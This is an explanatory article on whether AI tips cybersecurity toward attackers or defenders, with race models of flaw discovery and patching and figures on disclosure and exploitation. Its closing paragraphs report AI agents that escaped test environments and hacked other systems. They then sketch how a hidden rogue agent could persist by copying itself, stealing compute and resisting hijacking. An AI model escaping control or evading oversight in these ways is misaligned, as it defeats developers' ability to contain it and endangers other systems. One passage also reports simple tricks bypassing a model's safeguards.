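Defenders, however, can read their own source code, search a program for flaws before releasing it, and fix any they find. Withers accepts that AI has historically helped defenders by letting them monitor large networks and respond in real time. According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), AI could eventually shift the balance towards defenders, provided they keep investing and coordinate their efforts.

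The answer may also depend on the target. An essay on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, argues that AI will make the least difference to government attacks on large, well-funded organisations, because their bigger networks give their defensive AI more data to learn from. It makes an exception for governments that may gamble on a single dramatic strike as ordinary hacking gets harder. By the same argument, small organisations with little data and few staff are most at risk.

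### A race to find the same flaw

A simple model shows why the speed of repairs matters. Suppose a program contains a flaw that neither side knows about. Attackers and defenders find such flaws at random times, at average rates of *a* and *d* per year respectively. After defenders find the flaw, they need time *t* to deliver a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw.

The defenders find the flaw first with probability *d*/(*a* + *d*). The attackers can still find it while the defenders prepare the patch, and the chance that they don't is *e*^(−*at*). So the chance that the attackers have the flaw before the patch arrives is

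1 − [*d*/(*a* + *d*)] *e*^(−*at*)

| Attackers' rate per year | Defenders' rate per year | Time to patch | Chance that attackers have the flaw before the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | None | 9% |
| 1 | 10 | 3 months | 29% |
| 1 | 100 | 3 months | 23% |
| 10 | 100 | 3 months | 93% |
| 10 | 100 | 9 days | 29% |

With a three-month delay in patching, better searching soon stops helping the defenders. Even if they found every flaw immediately, the attackers would still have a 22% chance of finding any given flaw before it was patched. If AI makes both sides search ten times faster, the risk rises from 29% to 93%, even though the defenders still search ten times faster than the attackers. The defenders would also have to deliver patches ten times faster to bring the risk back to 29%.

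The model doesn't distinguish finding a flaw from using it, though attackers never use most of the flaws they could. It also doesn't account for some flaws being much harder to find than others. The two sides' discoveries may not be independent either, because similar AI tools tend to find the same flaws at about the same time, which makes a slow patch even more harmful. The largest omission is the period after the patch comes out, when many attacks begin.

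### After the patch comes out

Attackers can find the flaw that a patch fixes by comparing the old and new versions of the program. AI has made this quicker, as Epoch AI's finding about Firefox showed. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from the security company Rapid7 for July to September 2026, when attackers started using serious flaws an average of three days after disclosure. That average covers 43 flaws, all of which attackers used, so it is weak evidence about the typical flaw. VulnCheck, another security company, used a broader sample and found a median of 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025.

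Users are much slower. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that, according to Moody's, organisations typically take three months to patch the flaws that attackers exploit. If half of the remaining systems get the patch in every three-month period, then after three days

0.5^(3/90) ≈ 98%

of them are still open to attack, and after a week 95% are.

Defenders can have very little time to respond once a software flaw is made public. An estimated 100,000 medical providers use OpenEMR, a free program for keeping patients' records. VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in the program on 8 November and set up decoy copies of it in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers were using five of the flaws within 24 hours. Over the next 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks, all from 12 internet addresses.

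Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the program's maintainers privately and give them a deadline before publishing it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 the company will cut this deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The old deadline was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic now sees others finding the same flaw more often as models improve.

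In the race model, attackers who would take a year on average to find a flaw have a 22% chance of finding it within 90 days. If AI makes them ten times faster, the chance rises to 92%, and keeping the flaw secret for that long does little to protect users. A 30-day deadline would reduce the chance to 56%, but this helps only if the maintainers can produce a patch by then. Otherwise, attackers learn the details of an unpatched flaw when the deadline passes. Anthropic will therefore agree on longer timelines for some flaws that are slow to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure.

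### Discovery has outrun repair

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. On CyberGym, a test in which models look for known flaws in real programs, the best score rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Public records show that AI is helping people find more software flaws. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published vulnerabilities in 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on the German news site KIberblick, reports that VulnCheck's Josh Bressers credits AI with most of what the company is seeing. Part of the increase is because more organisations can now add entries to the official list, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such figures. But this can't explain why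 Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, which Krebs on Security reported was more than in any earlier full year. Microsoft credits language models for the volume.

The best public record of what happens to AI-found flaws comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 by early June. Anthropic also searches open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain, and publishes a ledger of the flaws it finds in them.

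In early November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. In a critical review of these figures, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck calculates that Anthropic added 11,813 possible flaws to its total between early September and early November, while fixes rose by only 15. Poireault (2026) describes the review in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

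The real number of repairs is higher. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the review with Anthropic's own dashboard, which counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, whether or not they replied to the report. That is still only about 12% of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported. Neither the review's count nor the dashboard's includes fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, which may partly explain its harsh tone.

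AI can find possible software flaws faster than people can check them. By October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software but had checked only about 6,000 by hand. Maintainers then have to check the reports again, and they often disagree about how serious a flaw is. In one analysis, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

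Repairs go faster when the finder does more of the work. In KIberblick's own small search, someone verifies every flaw and attaches a demonstration before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. So a large company that searches its own code can probably keep up with repairs, while a volunteer who gets a large number of reports from strangers may not.

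AI could also write the patches, but writing a correct one is difficult. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every route to the flaw while preserving the program's behaviour. They often fixed only some of the affected code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Newer models may do better, and six hard cases are little evidence of how models handle easy ones. But a bad patch can be worse than none, because people believe the flaw is fixed and stop looking at it.

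### What attackers have done so far

Attackers haven't made much use of the many new flaws. VulnCheck finds that they exploit about 1.4% of published vulnerabilities, a share that has stayed steady. At that share, doubling the total would raise the number of exploited flaws from about 670 to roughly 1,400. But in the first half of 2026, attackers began exploiting only about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much the same number as before.

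Those figures come from *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), which also reports that attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws researchers had found with AI. This shows that AI-found flaws are about as useful to attackers as any others. It doesn't show whether attackers or defenders find flaws faster, because defenders or researchers found most of the listed flaws first.

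A better measure of which side is ahead is how often attackers exploit a flaw before it becomes public. Of the flaws VulnCheck recorded as exploited in the first half of 2026, attackers had used 23% on or before the day they were made public, down from 29% in 2025. If AI were helping attackers find new flaws more than it helped defenders, this share should have risen. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity concludes that, for now, the strongest models are more likely to help defenders. The available evidence seems to support him, but a careful attacker could use a secret flaw for years without appearing in any of these figures.

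Another Lawfare article describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. Investigators know this because someone gave them the hacker's working files. But Rapid7 found that AI played an active part in only 8% of the threat reports it followed. In the documented cases, people still chose the targets and AI helped carry out the attacks. Some attackers split a harmful job across several conversations so that no single request looked suspicious.

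Tests on simulated networks show what AI can do without a human attacker. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which an intruder can take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had recorded.

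These networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and the tests did not penalise models for setting off alerts. A model that succeeds under these conditions might do badly on a defended network, especially if it needs many attempts at each step. The tests are therefore better evidence of whether AI can carry out a long attack than of whether it can do so unnoticed.

### Whether the flaws could run out

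In a 2014 talk, the security expert Dan Geer asked whether software flaws are sparse or dense. If a program has only a few, each repair makes it noticeably safer, and a thorough search might remove them all. If it has thousands, removing one hardly matters, because attackers will find another. Defenders would then do better to spend their money on limiting the damage from a break-in.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and releasing them, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works for flaws. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws in a program and a second team, working independently, finds 80. If 40 of the 80 were already on the first team's list, then the first team has found about half of what is there, and the total is about

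100 × 80/40 = 200

If the two lists shared only 4 flaws, the estimate would be 2,000.

Anthropic's observation that different finders increasingly find the same flaws therefore suggests that the flaws within reach of current AI are fairly sparse. Its ledger also supports this, since entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. VulnCheck thinks other people had found many of these flaws while the reports were waiting, but some of the duplicates may be repeats among Anthropic's own reports. The method also underestimates the total when both teams find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, as two similar AI models probably would.

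The program curl, which is widely used to transfer data over the internet, may have few serious flaws left that current models can find. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had examined 34 of them by early November. He confirmed six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, rejected 19, and was still undecided on the other nine. Stenberg's team has spent years making curl more secure, so most programs are presumably less secure. A more capable model might also find serious flaws in curl that current models miss.

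Programmers keep adding new flaws, so the total will probably never reach zero, but it could still fall a long way. If a program gains 20 flaws a year and defenders find and fix them at a yearly rate equal to half the current total, the total settles at 20/0.5, or 40. If AI makes the defenders ten times faster, it settles at 4. Even if programmers with AI tools wrote twice as much code with just as many flaws per line, it would settle at 8. This assumes that somebody fixes the flaws that are found, and in most open-source projects fixing has not sped up along with finding.

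### Old systems and stolen passwords

A patch protects only the people who install it. In the first week of September 2026, decoy computers recorded attempts to use flaws first published in 2017, 2018 and 2019, according to Zero Day Clock. Attackers presumably keep trying these flaws because some systems are still unpatched. Neither side needs AI to find flaws that have been public for years, and an AI that found every flaw in new software would not fix the old ones on those systems.

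*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about the organisations most exposed to this problem, which are slow to modernise and still depend on people to defend them. Many have been safe mainly because they weren't worth a skilled hacker's time. Suppose an attack takes an expert 20 hours at $100 an hour, and a small clinic has a 5% chance of paying a $10,000 ransom. The attacker would spend $2,000 to gain an average of $500. AISI's runs with GLM-5.2 cost about $46 each. GLM-5.2 couldn't finish the attack, but a model that could at that price would make the clinic, and many others like it, profitable to attack.

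An intruder who logs in with an employee's stolen password may not need a software flaw. The attackers who broke into the OpenEMR decoys took database passwords and installed a backdoor. Patching the program afterwards would not have been enough, because the owner would also have had to change the passwords and find the backdoor. AI that finds flaws in code gives defenders little help with this, though AI that watches for unusual logins might help.

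### Who gets the strongest models first

In the race model, the risk also depends heavily on which side gets a strong AI first. With *a* = 1, *d* = 10 and a three-month patch time, attackers have a 29% chance of getting a flaw before the patch if both sides start searching together. A five-month head start for defenders cuts this to about 2%, while the same head start for attackers raises it to 53%. Slower patching leaves more risk even when defenders start first. If patches took six months, the defenders' five-month head start would reduce the risk from 45% to 16%.

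Glasswing's partners had a head start of about five months. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's newer open-weight model could also build complete attacks by itself. In Anthropic's tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Z.ai had delayed the release for two weeks to test and strengthen those safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In one comparison, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

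*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) includes that comparison. It also reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. This is mildly reassuring, but victims often discover a break-in months later and may never learn which model the attacker used.

Restricting access also hurts defenders. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that small security teams and open-source developers need advanced tools as much as large companies do. The clinic in the example above would probably not get into a programme like Glasswing. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic has since widened access and in October merged its programmes for defenders into three tiers. The National Academies consider such restrictions useful for gaining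 time but unlikely to last. AISI's measurements support this prediction, since open models trailed the best closed ones at hacking by six to ten months through most of 2025 but by only four to seven months in July 2026.

This assumes that the strongest model starts out on the defenders' side. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. If an unreleased model did this deliberately and stayed hidden, it would have the head start. Even if its developer used an equally capable model for defence, patches would take just as long to reach everyone else.

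However, such a model would need more than a list of flaws. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) lists other things an AI agent might have to do to keep operating by itself, such as hiding behind a network of other computers, resisting hijacking and starting more copies of itself. The agent would have to steal or pay for computing power to run the copies. Data-centre operators could look for signs of this even if nobody had found the flaw that let the agent in.
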